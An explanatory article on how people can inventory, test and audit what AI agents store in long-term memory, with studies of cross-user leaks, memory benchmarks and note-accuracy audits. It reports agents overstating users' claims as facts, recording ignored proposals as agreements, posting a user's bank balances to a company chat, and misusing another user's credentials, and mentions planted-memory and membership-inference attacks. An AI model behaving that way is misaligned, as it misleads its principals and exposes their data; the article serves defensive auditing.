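# Verifying what AI agents learn and remember on people's behalf

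## How AI agents come to remember, and what there is to check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web, sending messages, editing files or paying bills. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Many agents now keep information from one day to the next, such as notes, user profiles, lists of unfinished tasks and procedures that worked before. This information affects later decisions, including some that the principal never reviews. Verifying an agent's memory means finding out what it contains, whether the contents are accurate, where they came from, whether anyone has altered them, which decisions they influenced and whether a deleted item is gone.

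### Why a model needs a memory store

A language model works only from its weights, the numbers set by training, and its context, the text it receives for one step of work. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, defines context as the set of tokens, or word fragments, that go into the model when it generates a reply. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so when a session ends and its context disappears, the agent loses whatever it worked out. A coding assistant, for example, has to rediscover in each new session how its team likes tests written.

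Developers give an agent a memory store, the files or databases in which it keeps information between sessions. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes an agent that sleeps most of the time. When an event wakes it, it works through a session, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The next session starts with an empty context, into which the software places some of the saved text.

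Memory can improve an agent's performance substantially. Park's (2026) Korean-language digest of Anthropic's research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, reports a test in which an agent answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, the agent saw the correct solution and could write notes for itself. Each question started a new session, and only the note files carried over. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a score of 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it.

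If an agent forgets everything between tasks, an inspector has little to check beyond whether the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorised. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories, points out that these checks are not enough once stored information can steer or even authorise the next action. A summary from months ago can outweigh fresh evidence simply because the agent's memory search ranks it higher.

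### One memory, from first mention to deletion

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example of how one remark can end up in several records. Alice tells her agent that her new door code is 74200. That evening the agent writes a note summarizing the day and stores a separate fact, "Alice's door code is 74200". The following week it uses the note to add an entry to her profile. Four records now contain the code, counting Alice's original message.

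The life of a memory begins when the agent observes something. Alice's message is a source, meaning an input that the agent received; a web page or the output of a tool would be one as well. Next comes the decision to write, which the agent has to take before it knows what later tasks will require, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out. The result is a derived memory: a note, summary, extracted fact or embedding that the agent made from sources or from earlier memories. (An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, which lets software find related memories even where the wording differs.)

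Earlier memories can shape new ones. In mem0, an open-source memory system that Ameur and colleagues examined, the software searches the store for anything related to the new messages and gives both to a language model. The model then writes new memories, which later searches will retrieve. In one run on a standard set of long test conversations, the model produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversational turns.

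Many systems then consolidate what they have stored by merging, summarising and rewriting it, often between sessions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI call this "dreaming". Anthropic's developer documentation describes a job that takes an existing store and 1 to 100 past transcripts, then produces a second, reorganised store. According to a description quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's version for ChatGPT runs in the background and draws on many conversations without waiting for a request to remember anything. Consolidation keeps a store usable, but it is also the step at which a memory most easily loses its provenance, the record of who or what supplied it, when, and how it changed. For example, the weekly profile may still include Alice's code long after any link to her message has gone.

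Retrieval brings a memory back into the context, where it can affect what the agent does. Suppose Alice goes away and asks the agent to arrange a plumber. The agent searches its store, finds the profile entry and texts 74200 to the plumber. The number is now on the plumber's phone, and editing the store won't remove it from there.

Suppose next that Alice changes the lock. A typical system replaces the old fact with the new one, but Ding and colleagues found that systems rarely re-examine the summaries and procedures they derived from the old value. The agent may therefore have one code in its list of facts and another in its profile of Alice. Deletion has the same problem. If Alice asks the agent to forget her message and the software deletes only that message, the fact, the summary and the profile entry remain. The code may also remain in unused pages of the database, in the search index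 and in last night's backup.

Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in test conversations and had a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, write the memory. The model copied the exact secret into at least one derived memory in 14 cases, and the secret's topic in 22. Alice therefore cannot assume either that copies exist or that none do. To know where to look, she would need a lineage graph, which links each derived memory to everything that went into it.

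### Four places where learning can sit

What an inspector can find out depends heavily on where the agent has put what it learned.

The current context is the most accessible place, because it is text that anyone with a log of the session can read in full. Without a log, the text is lost when the session closes. Unless the developer labels where each part of the text came from, a sentence from Alice and a sentence from a web page can look alike. Finding information in the context also doesn't prove that the model used it. Ding and colleagues cite experiments in which models made poor use of information in the middle of a long context.

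Readable stores (files, databases and graphs) last longer and give an inspector the most to examine. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that a developer can export, with an audit log that records changes in order and shows which agent and session a memory came from. The developer can also redact content from the history or roll back to an earlier version. A graph can add the dates between which a fact held, though according to Ding and colleagues it rarely records who authorised replacing one fact with another. Besides facts about Alice, such stores may contain permissions, login credentials, open commitments, the conditions under which an agent should act unprompted, and skills, which the survey also counts and which are stored procedures that an agent reuses in later tasks. An inspector who reads only the notes will miss a credential that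 still works after Alice meant it to expire.

Some systems keep memory as compressed machine states, which nobody can read as text. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. MemT-1.0 keeps its memory in a grid of numbers that every new input modifies, while the model's trained weights stay fixed. KVUse, a recommendation system, saves a user's profile as a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results a model computes while processing a text so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Reading the text behind a cache can mislead an auditor. In a study of another system, R²ECAP, reusing the cache and recomputing it from the same visible text sometimes led to different decisions, because the cache carried over information from the context in which the system had built it. An inspector therefore needs a record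 of the inputs and of the model that processed them, and also has to test the system's behaviour.

Finally, further training can put an agent's experience into the model's weights. A fact learned this way is spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes, rather than stored in its own row or file, so an inspector has to infer what the model has learned largely from how it behaves. Some designs confine new learning to small add-on modules, which at least keeps a bad update out of the main model. But none of the systems of this kind that Ding and colleagues reviewed could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse that update without repeating the whole course of training. A written lesson and a change in weights may encode the same know-how, but a principal can read, trace and delete only the written lesson.

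### Five requirements, and what they leave out

Lin and colleagues have proposed a standard, Verifiable Memory Governance, for what a memory system should be able to demonstrate. The first of its five requirements is authorised writing, which means that every entry must come from an authenticated source and pass a check before it is stored, so that a web page cannot add a new door code as though Alice had supplied it. Provenance must also be visible, so that an auditor can trace any entry back through each summary and merger to the event that started it. Retrieval must return only entries that the person asking may currently see. If Alice's housemate shares the agent and then moves out, the agent should stop giving him the code.

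The remaining two concern repair. The operator must keep recovery points from which to restore the memory, and restoring it must preserve later decisions. For example, restoring Tuesday's copy must not bring back a code that Alice deleted on Wednesday. Finally, forgetting must be verified. After a deletion, probing the system should expose the deleted content at a rate no higher than a limit set before the test.

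All five apply within a boundary that the evaluator declares in advance, naming the logs, summaries, indexes and copies that count. This is reasonable, since nobody can certify a copy they don't control, but a system can therefore pass while the code is still in the plumber's messages. When a supplier says its product meets such a standard, the boundary is the first thing to read.

The requirements also do little to ensure accuracy. If Alice mistypes 72400 as 74200, the entry can satisfy all of them even though the code won't open the door. The agent can also introduce errors, as when an authorised summariser turns a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that before an agent acts on a stored value, it also needs to check the value's factual basis and its own permission to act.

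An agent can also misuse a correct memory. It may retrieve a correct code on Alice's instructions, then include it in a message to a courier who needed only the street address. An empty memory store, however, would trivially meet several of the requirements, because they apply only to entries that exist. To guard against this, the proposal pairs the five requirements with a test of useful work. The agent must reach a minimum score on tasks that depend on memory, and the evaluator must set that minimum above the same agent's score with its memory switched off.

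Alice's trust in her agent is her own attitude, so she can trust it a great deal even if it doesn't deserve it. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and the people who run it. Checks on the agent's memory give her evidence of trustworthiness, so she can rely on the agent as much as the evidence justifies.

### Where the research has gone

Researchers have given these needs very uneven attention. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works, most of them published between 2023 and 2026, and recorded which stages of the memory life cycle each one dealt with. They divide the cycle into ten stages, more finely than the account above, and one work can count towards several.

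| Stage | Works (of 435) | What is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 269 | Tests of whether the person asking may see the result |
| Write | 200 | An origin and a permission attached to each new note |
| Act | 141 | Records linking side effects to the memories behind them |
| Organise | 128 | Summaries that keep their sources and do not mix users |
| Update | 127 | Re-examination of notes derived from the old value |
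| Audit | 88 | Records of origin for an auditor to follow |
| Validate | 87 | A gate between writing a note and relying on it |
| Observe | 68 | Rules on what to record that look beyond usefulness |
| Forget | 66 | Deletion that reaches derived copies |
| Rollback | 27 | A link from a bad memory to the decisions it caused |

Retrieval appears in 62% of the surveyed works and rollback in 6%. The survey concludes that the field has concentrated on accumulating and retrieving stored information, and much less on governing, recovering or relinquishing it.

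The counts are rough. Ding and colleagues call them scoping estimates, not a census, and the boundaries between stages leave room for judgement. Still, a second reader who labelled 236 of the works without seeing the original labels agreed fairly well (0.82 for the stages). Ding and colleagues also searched specifically for work on governance published under other names, including in the literature on databases, distributed systems and formal verification. That should have raised the counts for the neglected stages, but the imbalance remained.

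It is shrinking, at least in part. The share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% to 46% over the period, with 2026 still incomplete when the survey appeared in June. Rollback alone stayed under 10%. The 27 works on rollback cover quite different operations, from restoring a stored fact to compensating for a half-finished task or undoing a payment. None of them reports how often recovery succeeds after a memory has become corrupted, or what resources it takes. Newer work has begun to test restoration. In November, Lin and colleagues cited ChronoMem, which restores snapshots of an agent's whole memory. It does not cover arbitrary effects outside the memory store, so it would restore a clean set of notes for Alice, but the plumber would still have her code.

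## Finding out what an agent keeps and who can retrieve it

An inventory lists what an agent has stored, where the copies are, and which people or other agents can retrieve them. Alice needs one before she can correct or delete anything, because she can't ask the agent to delete a profile entry she has never seen.

### Taking the inventory

Alice should start with the provider's documentation, which sets out what the system should be keeping. For example, according to Mozilla's help page *Memories in Smart Window*, Firefox may build its first memories from up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first. It stores them on the user's device, although Mozilla's servers briefly process the browsing data to produce them. Firefox updates the memories in the background, for instance after the user has visited at least 30 new pages, so a list copied today may be out of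 date next week.

Details about what an agent keeps and who can retrieve it are often hard to find. The Quebec AI institute Mila complains in a WebWire press release, *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, that providers scatter them across privacy policies, technical documents and promotional pages.

Next Alice opens the memory settings and notes which kinds of memory are on, which entries she can see and which she can edit. She should expect entries she never asked for, because background processes such as ChatGPT's "dreaming" can add them.

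If the provider offers an export, she should take one and date it. She can search the file for "74200" and compare it with a later export to see what the agent has added.

An export rarely covers every copy. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026), which proposes a common memory format, describes agent memory as fragmented across providers' own features, application databases, session histories, unstructured files and search indexes. A single fact can also take several forms. In an example from *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a fact about someone's work arrives with a photo of their workspace. The system may create a text entry, an image file, an embedding of each, links in a graph and further derived facts, and most systems keep no record connecting them. Alice would check the following places for her door code.

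| Copy | What it may contain | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Her original message | Search the conversation history for the code |
| Summaries and profiles | The code, perhaps reworded or merged with other facts | Search the export for the code and for "door" |
| Embeddings and indexes | Numbers computed from the text, often stored beside the text | Ask the operator what the index holds |
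| Caches | Saved intermediate results from processing the text | Ask the operator how long they last |
| Backups | Earlier versions of all of these | Ask the operator for the schedule |
| Shared files | Anything the agent wrote down during a task | Search every folder the agent can write to |

Information can persist in ordinary files outside an agent's official memory, so the inventory must cover those files as well as the messages the agent sends. According to Mila's press release, a technology executive set up a personal agent to review his bank accounts, and it posted his balances and biggest expenses to his company's Slack chat.

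### What users and developers can see

How much of this Alice can do herself depends on the product. Some agents keep their memory in plain files, which anyone with access can read, copy and edit in a text editor. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, puts Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and OpenClaw (an open-source personal agent) in this group. Other designs divide memory between several stores. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, separates the saved state of one conversation from the store that many conversations share, so an inventory of a LangGraph agent has to include both.

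Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for developers, offers a fuller set of controls besides its exportable files. Its memory feature, released as a public beta, lets several agents share a store with different permissions. A company might let all its agents read one store of general policies but not change it, and let them read and write to a separate store for each customer. The permissions matter to the inventory because they show which agents could have written a given entry.

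A developer can use the service's change history to work backwards from an entry. Suppose Alice's agent runs on this service and her profile contains a door code she doesn't recognise. The developer can look up the entry in the audit log, find which agent wrote it and in which session, and compare it with the earlier version. Each update also appears in the developer's console as an event within the session. But a session may include both Alice's messages and web pages the agent read, so the developer may still have to read through it to find out where the code came from.

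These are controls for developers. If Alice uses an app that another company has built on the service, she sees only what that company chooses to show her, and would have to ask it for the rest. (The law may give her a right to an answer.)

### Why the agent's own account is only a lead

The last step of the inventory is to ask the agent what it remembers and compare its answer with the export. Alice should do this in a new session, so that the agent cannot repeat the current conversation.

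In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) measured how good such answers are. They loaded past conversations into five memory systems and, in 320 scenarios, had a user ask the agent what it had stored on a topic. A language model acting as judge marked each answer on whether it reported every relevant memory, where each came from and whether it was still current, and on whether it left out invented and unrelated details. The systems' average marks ranged from 66% to 84%. The judge could give half marks, so the best system's 84% doesn't mean that 84% of its answers were complete.

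The marks don't show whether the agent failed to find a memory or found it and left it out. Both probably happen. A simple baseline scored highest by showing the model the most recent stored text, up to a limit, without searching. It still lost 16 points, so better search alone might not close the gap. The researchers also compared answers with what they had loaded, assuming the system had kept it. Alice's export is a better reference because it shows what the system did keep.

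Search can leave an agent without relevant records that its store holds. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a case in mem0, the open-source system from the earlier example. Its store correctly recorded that a login service depended on Redis, a database. When the researchers asked what the service depended on, two stored records were relevant, but mem0 returned only one of them, along with 17 irrelevant records.

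*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about private information. The researchers compared agents that saw only the memories a search had selected with agents that saw the full exported store. The first group disclosed less, possibly in part because the search had left some memories out. So an agent that says nothing about Alice's health may still have notes on it, and a differently worded question could bring them up.

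A stored instruction can be harder to notice than a stored fact. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI research tool to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful material in the field later appeared as preprints and company white papers, and the tool filtered it out for months without showing an error. Illingworth found the instruction by reading the memory file, and writes that asking the tool to state its rules would not have revealed it. This is one person's experience, but it shows how users can lose track of instructions they wrote themselves. Some memory stores are also easier to read in full than others. Illingworth mentions an Anthropic test in which two models played the video game Pokémon Red, and one kept nine memory files while the other kept 413.

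The agent's answer is most useful where it disagrees with the export. Suppose Alice's export has 40 entries and the agent lists 31 memories, 29 of which match. She would have missed 11 entries if she had relied on the agent's answer alone. One of the two extra memories, her dentist's name, turns up in a file that the agent wrote in a project folder, so her inventory was incomplete. She can't find the other anywhere. The agent may have made it up, or there may be a store that the export doesn't include, and she should ask the provider which.

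Without an export, an owner can still test whether the agent remembers particular facts. Lin and colleagues describe an attack, MRM-MIA, that combines the results of several recall questions to infer whether a known item is in an agent's memory. She could use the same approach, but only for facts she already suspects the agent has.

### A standard description and a test suite

Alice would have less to piece together if providers described their memory systems in a common format. Mila and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, have drafted one called the Agent Memory System Card. In its 3 December post announcing the template, Mozilla argues that memory should live with the user, who should choose what each agent may release, and that people should be able to compare memory systems "the same way you compare cars" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable*).

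A completed card records what a system remembers, how information enters and leaves it, where the data is stored, what users can view, edit and delete, and what evidence supports the claims about performance. Testing the agent's behaviour can't easily establish some of this, such as where the data is stored or whether a user can move it to another product. The card is the developer's own account, but it gives Alice specific claims to check. If it lists an edit function, she can change an entry and ask about it in a new session.

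With funding from Mozilla, Mila built HEAMS (Holistic Evaluation of Agent Memory Systems) for the parts of the card that concern behaviour. It has ten benchmarks: five for performance, one for security and four for privacy and user control. It records costs throughout and reports the results side by side rather than as one score. Each test starts with an empty memory, loads a history into it, gives the agent questions or requests, marks the outcome and then erases everything. Within each benchmark, Goel and colleagues used the same agent and changed only the memory system, so that differences in the results would come from the memory.

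The researchers tested six set-ups. One had no memory, and the baseline showed the model recent text. Mem0 extracts short facts. Letta has an internal agent that manages its notes, and HippoRAG 2 builds a graph of people and things, which it uses to find original passages. MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, stores each input as written. In the privacy test, the agent had to write a message to someone outside, using a memory that held details both suitable and unsuitable for that person. The table gives rounded percentages.

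| System | Correct answers about very long conversations | Helpful messages | Messages that leaked a private detail | Marks for describing its memory | Deletion requests that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 16 | 34 | 3 | – | – |
| Recent text | 30 | 95 | 69 | 84 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 45 | 77 | 69 | 81 | 0 |
| Letta | 46 | 76 | 62 | 66 | 19 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60 | 95 | 72 | 82 | 0 |
| MilaMem | 57 | 75 | 58 | 83 | 47 |

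HippoRAG 2 was the most accurate on these long conversations and also leaked most often. MilaMem was almost as accurate and leaked least among the systems with a memory. A buyer could not have predicted how often either system leaked from the accuracy figures alone. MilaMem leaked less partly because it shared less of everything. Its messages included 63% of the details that were suitable to share, compared with 96% for HippoRAG 2.

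Adding a check to MilaMem helped more. A language model reviewed each retrieved memory and withheld sensitive ones unless the task clearly needed them. The share of messages with a leak fell from 58% to 32%, while the share that were helpful fell only from 75% to 70%.

The systems did poorly on user control. None carried out more than 6 of 164 requests to change a fact, though the standard was strict. The agent also had to give the updated answer wherever another fact depended on the changed one, without mentioning the old version. Some of the zero scores reflect the test set-up. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its identification number, but the software connecting it to HEAMS didn't offer that function. The researchers also tested instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information". MilaMem couldn't follow these on its own. With a filter on what it stored, it later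 recalled at most 15 of the 96 prohibited facts, but it also lost about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep.

The security evidence comes from MilaMem alone. It had the best score of all six on LongMemEval, a standard memory benchmark, yet it resisted only 40% of 360 attempts to steer its answers with planted memories. Screening memories both when they were stored and when they were retrieved raised this to 89%. These results show that good recall can coexist with weak security, but they aren't enough to rank the products. Each result comes from a single run of one configuration, and nobody compared the judge model's marks with human judgements. HEAMS also covers only memory that belongs to one person, so Alice can't use it to find out whether someone else can retrieve hers.

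### How one user's memories reach another

Many services hold all their users' memories in one collection, mainly because separate collections add overhead. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes this trade-off at RedNote, a Chinese social media service that must manage memories for 400 million users. If each user had a separate collection, each collection would need its own indexes, log and settings. A pooled collection shares these across users but mixes their records, so the software relies on a filter by user ID to keep them apart.

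Without such a filter, a search by meaning returns the entries closest to the question, whoever they belong to. If Alice's housemate Ben asks his own agent about the door code, the closest entry may be Alice's. Mudgal and colleagues (2026) traced leaks between simulated users to this cause in *MemLeak*, a different paper from Wang and Zhang's of the same name. According to Lin and colleagues, any one of three measures blocked the path. The operator can divide the store by user, filter the search by recorded owner, or check the owner of each result before it enters the model's context.

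The last two depend on a correct record of ownership, which software can lose. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system whose consolidation step extracted facts from stored conversations but left their owner field blank. The system treated a blank owner as permission for everyone to read the facts. The developers caught this before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original memory.

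A filter also has to cover every route to the data. *Structured Belief State* found that a system called AgentMemory failed its test of isolation between users, and a later bug report identified a shared search function that did not filter by agent. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes 192 attempts to read memories on a live service, 164 of which the service should have refused. Any caller within the same customer account who had a memory's ID could fetch it directly, because that route ignored the limits set for individual agents. The operators fixed the flaw the next day.

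*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) presents a design that checks permission centrally on every route. In 450 trials with all memories set to private, no agent could retrieve another agent's memories. But the design doesn't verify users' identities, so if the system mistook Ben for Alice, it would give him her memories.

### A seeded-fact test

Alice can test the separation herself by storing a unique, harmless fact and trying to retrieve it from elsewhere. She might choose "The label on my seed tin reads 58213". A random five-digit number is useful because an agent would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. The fact should be harmless because a copy may survive after she deletes it.

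She first asks about the tin from her own account and, with Ben's help, from his, to confirm that neither agent has an answer. She then tells her agent the fact in a project called Home, asks it to remember, and checks that the number appears in her export. Without that check, if the number doesn't come up later, it might only mean that the agent never saved it. Finally, she asks for the number in new sessions.

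| Who asks | Expected answer | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, in Home | 58213 | The search missed the entry |
| Alice, in a project called Work | None if the provider promises separate projects, otherwise 58213 | The boundary between projects isn't where the documentation puts it |
| Ben, in his own account | No knowledge of the fact | A route to the data ignores ownership, or the system confused the two users |

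Ben should never include the number in his questions, because his own agent might save it and repeat it in a later test, which would look like a leak. He should vary the wording of his questions and try a task in which the fact would be useful, such as listing the things in the garden shed.

Refusals need careful reading because they can reveal information. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that several people share, found cases where a system withheld a protected record but confirmed what kind of record it was. If Ben's agent answers that it can't disclose the number on Alice's tin, it has revealed that she has a tin with a number on it.

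An agent can retrieve the seeded fact into Ben's context without mentioning it in its reply. In simulated tests with shared memory, *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) found that agents often saw another user's login details but rarely used them. They misused them mainly when the memory lacked the current user's own details and another user's were recorded as belonging to the current user. A developer running the seeded-fact test should therefore check what the search returned as well as what the agent replied. The paper recommends recording each memory's owner when it is written, using the login session as evidence, as well as separating the store by user.

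Testers can also put the fact in a file to see what the agent picks up without being told. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) planted private details in files with bland names, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt". The researchers could then tell where a leak began by checking whether the agent opened the file and whether the details reached the text passed to the memory-writing step, the user's own store, or another user's store.

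One round of questions is a weak test. If Ben asks 30 independent questions and none reveals the number, the leak rate for questions of that kind could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit after *n* attempts without a leak is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, so he would need about 300 such attempts to bring it down to 1%. Even after the 450 clean trials in the centrally checked design, the rate could be as high as about 0.7%. Questions asked through the chat window also can't test whether someone could retrieve the number by a route that the chat window doesn't use.

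Alice should repeat the test after the agent has consolidated its memory, since a fault like the blank owner field would appear only then. She should also repeat it when access changes. Lin and colleagues propose comparing three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. If Alice gives Ben access to Home, his agent should be able to find 58213. After she removes him, his agent should no longer be able to find it, even in a summary the agent wrote while he was a member.

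## Checking stored notes against what happened

Once Alice knows which notes her agent holds, she can compare them with the messages, web pages and tool results they came from. Someone may have planted a false note, or the agent may have drawn the wrong lesson from a task. Ordinary note-taking also produces errors, even when everyone involved is honest.

### How honest note-taking goes wrong

If Alice says that Ben will probably move out in June and the agent saves "Ben is moving out in June", the note states her guess as a fact. The agent then has no reason to check it in the next session.

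Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how much such wording matters. Five language models decided whether to grant an employee's access requests, using a stored note about her clearance. The note falsely described her as an administrator, when she was only allowed to view files. With the claim stated flatly, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. With "probably" added, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. Adding "a user states" to the flat version made a clear difference for only one of the five. The 81% depends on the mix of requests in the test, so only the comparison between wordings is informative.

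Agents often strengthen claims in this way without being asked. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models on two open-source personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task a user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat, for example that throwing belongings away is never the right way to declutter. Three neutral questions followed in a new session, with only the agent's notes carried over. In 38.8% of runs the agent stored the claim with more authority than the user had given it, such as by recording it as a lasting preference or a standard procedure. In 25.0% the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user.

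Averaged over four measures, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so part of that gap may reflect claims they found convincing anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task. The newest models relied on such claims less often, though their rate was still 40.8% when they had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when they had not.

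An agent can also mistake its own proposal for an agreement. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 160 scenarios. In one, the agent offers to accept all future invitations whenever the user's calendar is free, and the user doesn't answer but asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Each scenario has five versions, in which the user accepts the proposal, accepts it with a limit, ignores it, accepts it and later changes it, or never receives it. The researchers ran the conversations through Hermes-Agent and another personal agent, OpenJarvis, each with two models, and examined the notes.

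The agents kept 22% to 65% of the ignored proposals. They recorded 86% to 100% of these as confirmed information or facts about the user. Multiplying the two rates for each set-up shows that 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals became false agreements.

The stored notes also left out conditions that users had placed on their agreement. Some users accepted the proposal only for certain cases, such as invitations from friends in a painting class. Hermes-Agent kept the limit in 59–73% of the limited agreements it stored, and OpenJarvis in only 4–11%. OpenJarvis extracts facts one turn at a time, and its notes have no specific place to record whether the user agreed or to what.

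A note can be false even when each detail in it has a source. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a man called Tim who said that he was learning the violin and that he had been playing the piano again for about four months. The agent recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. Checking "violin" and "four months" separately would miss the error, because Tim mentioned both.

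Consolidation gives such errors more chances to occur. Liu and Zhao tracked how notes by two models changed as the notes were repeatedly rewritten. At first, 12–16% of the notes misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done. By the fourth round, 78–93% did. The set of notes and the settings varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

### Facts that go out of date

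Other notes are accurate when the agent writes them and become false later. Kwon also tested conversations in which an employee really had been an administrator and then lost the role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, both updated their notes, and the agent did not wrongly grant any of the 16 requests. When the agent did not see the change, both products kept an unqualified statement that she had been promoted to administrator. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

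These numbers are small, but any comparison of a note with the agent's history will miss a change that the history doesn't contain. A second source can reveal such a change. In a related test, Kwon let three models check the note against a staff directory, and none of them wrongly granted a request. The directory was always correct in that test, but a real one may not be.

Old notes can make an agent perform worse even when it receives new evidence. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to choose the right tool for a series of tasks. At one point, the tool that had worked stopped working and a different one became correct. During this period, an agent with an append-only memory, which never retires old notes, succeeded in 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

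TEPA, the researchers' own design, reached 95%. It files each note under a key that identifies the note's subject and counts how often later evidence confirms or contradicts it. A note with *s* confirmations and *f* contradictions scores (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). If the score is below 0.3 after at least five observations, TEPA removes the note from ordinary searches but keeps a copy in an archive for auditors. Under this rule alone, a note with ten confirmations would still appear in searches after 24 contradictions. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note if its recent success rate falls below 34%, once three outcomes are available.

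Overwriting old notes did no better than the append-only memory in this simulation, because the agent wrote a note only after a success, so failures with the old tool never displaced the old note. In another test, where the agent was told each new fact directly, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89%. So overwriting should be enough if Alice tells the agent her new door code, but not if the agent has to infer from failed attempts that the old one no longer works. The tool simulation used a fixed program instead of a live model, which isolates the effect of the memory rule but leaves out a model's judgement. TEPA also depends on recognising that two notes are about the same subject, and it scored only 4% on questions that required linking several facts.

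An agent that replaces notes too readily will also make mistakes. In a test where half the cases call for an update and half involve a rumour the agent should ignore, an agent that always updates and one that never does will both score 50%. Ding and Wu (2026) therefore measure updating and ignoring rumours separately in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*. The six memory systems they tested scored between 42% and 88% overall. Most did worse on questions about a fact's source or the order of events than on questions about a fact's current value.

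### Writing notes that keep their doubts

Notes are easier to check if they include how certain each claim is. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of recording certainty. For each of 60 claims, one note put the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them in labelled fields, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed each note, along with seven others, into a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. A reader model that wasn't told the note's original format judged whether the compressed text still expressed the doubt.

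| Test | Labelled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Kwon published a prediction before running the test on new claims, which makes it less likely that the original 60 claims happened to favour labels. Adding more words to the bracketed version didn't help. Labels reduce the loss of doubt but don't prevent it. With Haiku, the doubt still disappeared about 70% of the time, sometimes along with the claim itself. Labels also worked poorly when sources disagreed, because the format had only one field for the source. Their advantage was small when the word limits were looser.

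Chen and colleagues used a similar remedy for proposals. Their ledger records who proposed an arrangement, any limits on it, and whether it is confirmed, pending, revised or rejected. The agent checks the ledger before taking an important action. Each test scenario had two versions, one in which the user had accepted the proposal and one in which the user had not. An agent succeeded only if it acted in the first and asked in the second. For agents that could see the whole conversation history, the ledger and its checks raised the success rate from 6% to 56% with one model and from 13% to 49% with another.

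It can be hard for an agent to tell what a user has agreed to. Among 395 proposals in real chatbot conversations, users explicitly accepted 7% without conditions. In 41% of cases they carried on with the suggested activity, which might mean they agreed temporarily or permanently.

### Auditing a random sample

Alice can read all 40 of her entries, but a company whose agent has written 5,000 notes needs to check a sample. It should number every note in an export and use a random number generator to pick which ones to check. If it audits only the notes that the agent lists or that a search returns, it will miss the ones that rarely come up.

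Next, the auditor finds the source of each note in the full history. Some systems attach citations, but these are often incomplete. Liu and Zhao audited 400 unedited notes, half from each of two sets of long test conversations. They judged each note first against the passages it cited, then with up to 12 more passages that a keyword search found in earlier messages. The citations were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one set and 51.0% in the other. The wider search found support for 60% of the notes with insufficient citations, so an auditor who relied on citations alone would have rejected many sound notes. Still, 17–21% of all notes remained unsupported.

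The auditor then breaks the note into separate claims. "She moved to Boston because of her new job" contains three claims: that she moved to Boston, that she has a new job, and that the job was the reason she moved. The note passes only if the history supports all three.

| Label | Meaning | Example from Alice's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The history backs the whole note | She gave the code as 74200, and the note agrees |
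| Overstated | The note adds something or drops a doubt or condition | "Ben is moving out in June", when she said "probably" |
| Contradicted | The history at the time said otherwise | "The dentist is on Mill Road", when she said Hill Road |
| Outdated | The note was right, but a later message changed the fact | 74200, after she told the agent about the new lock |

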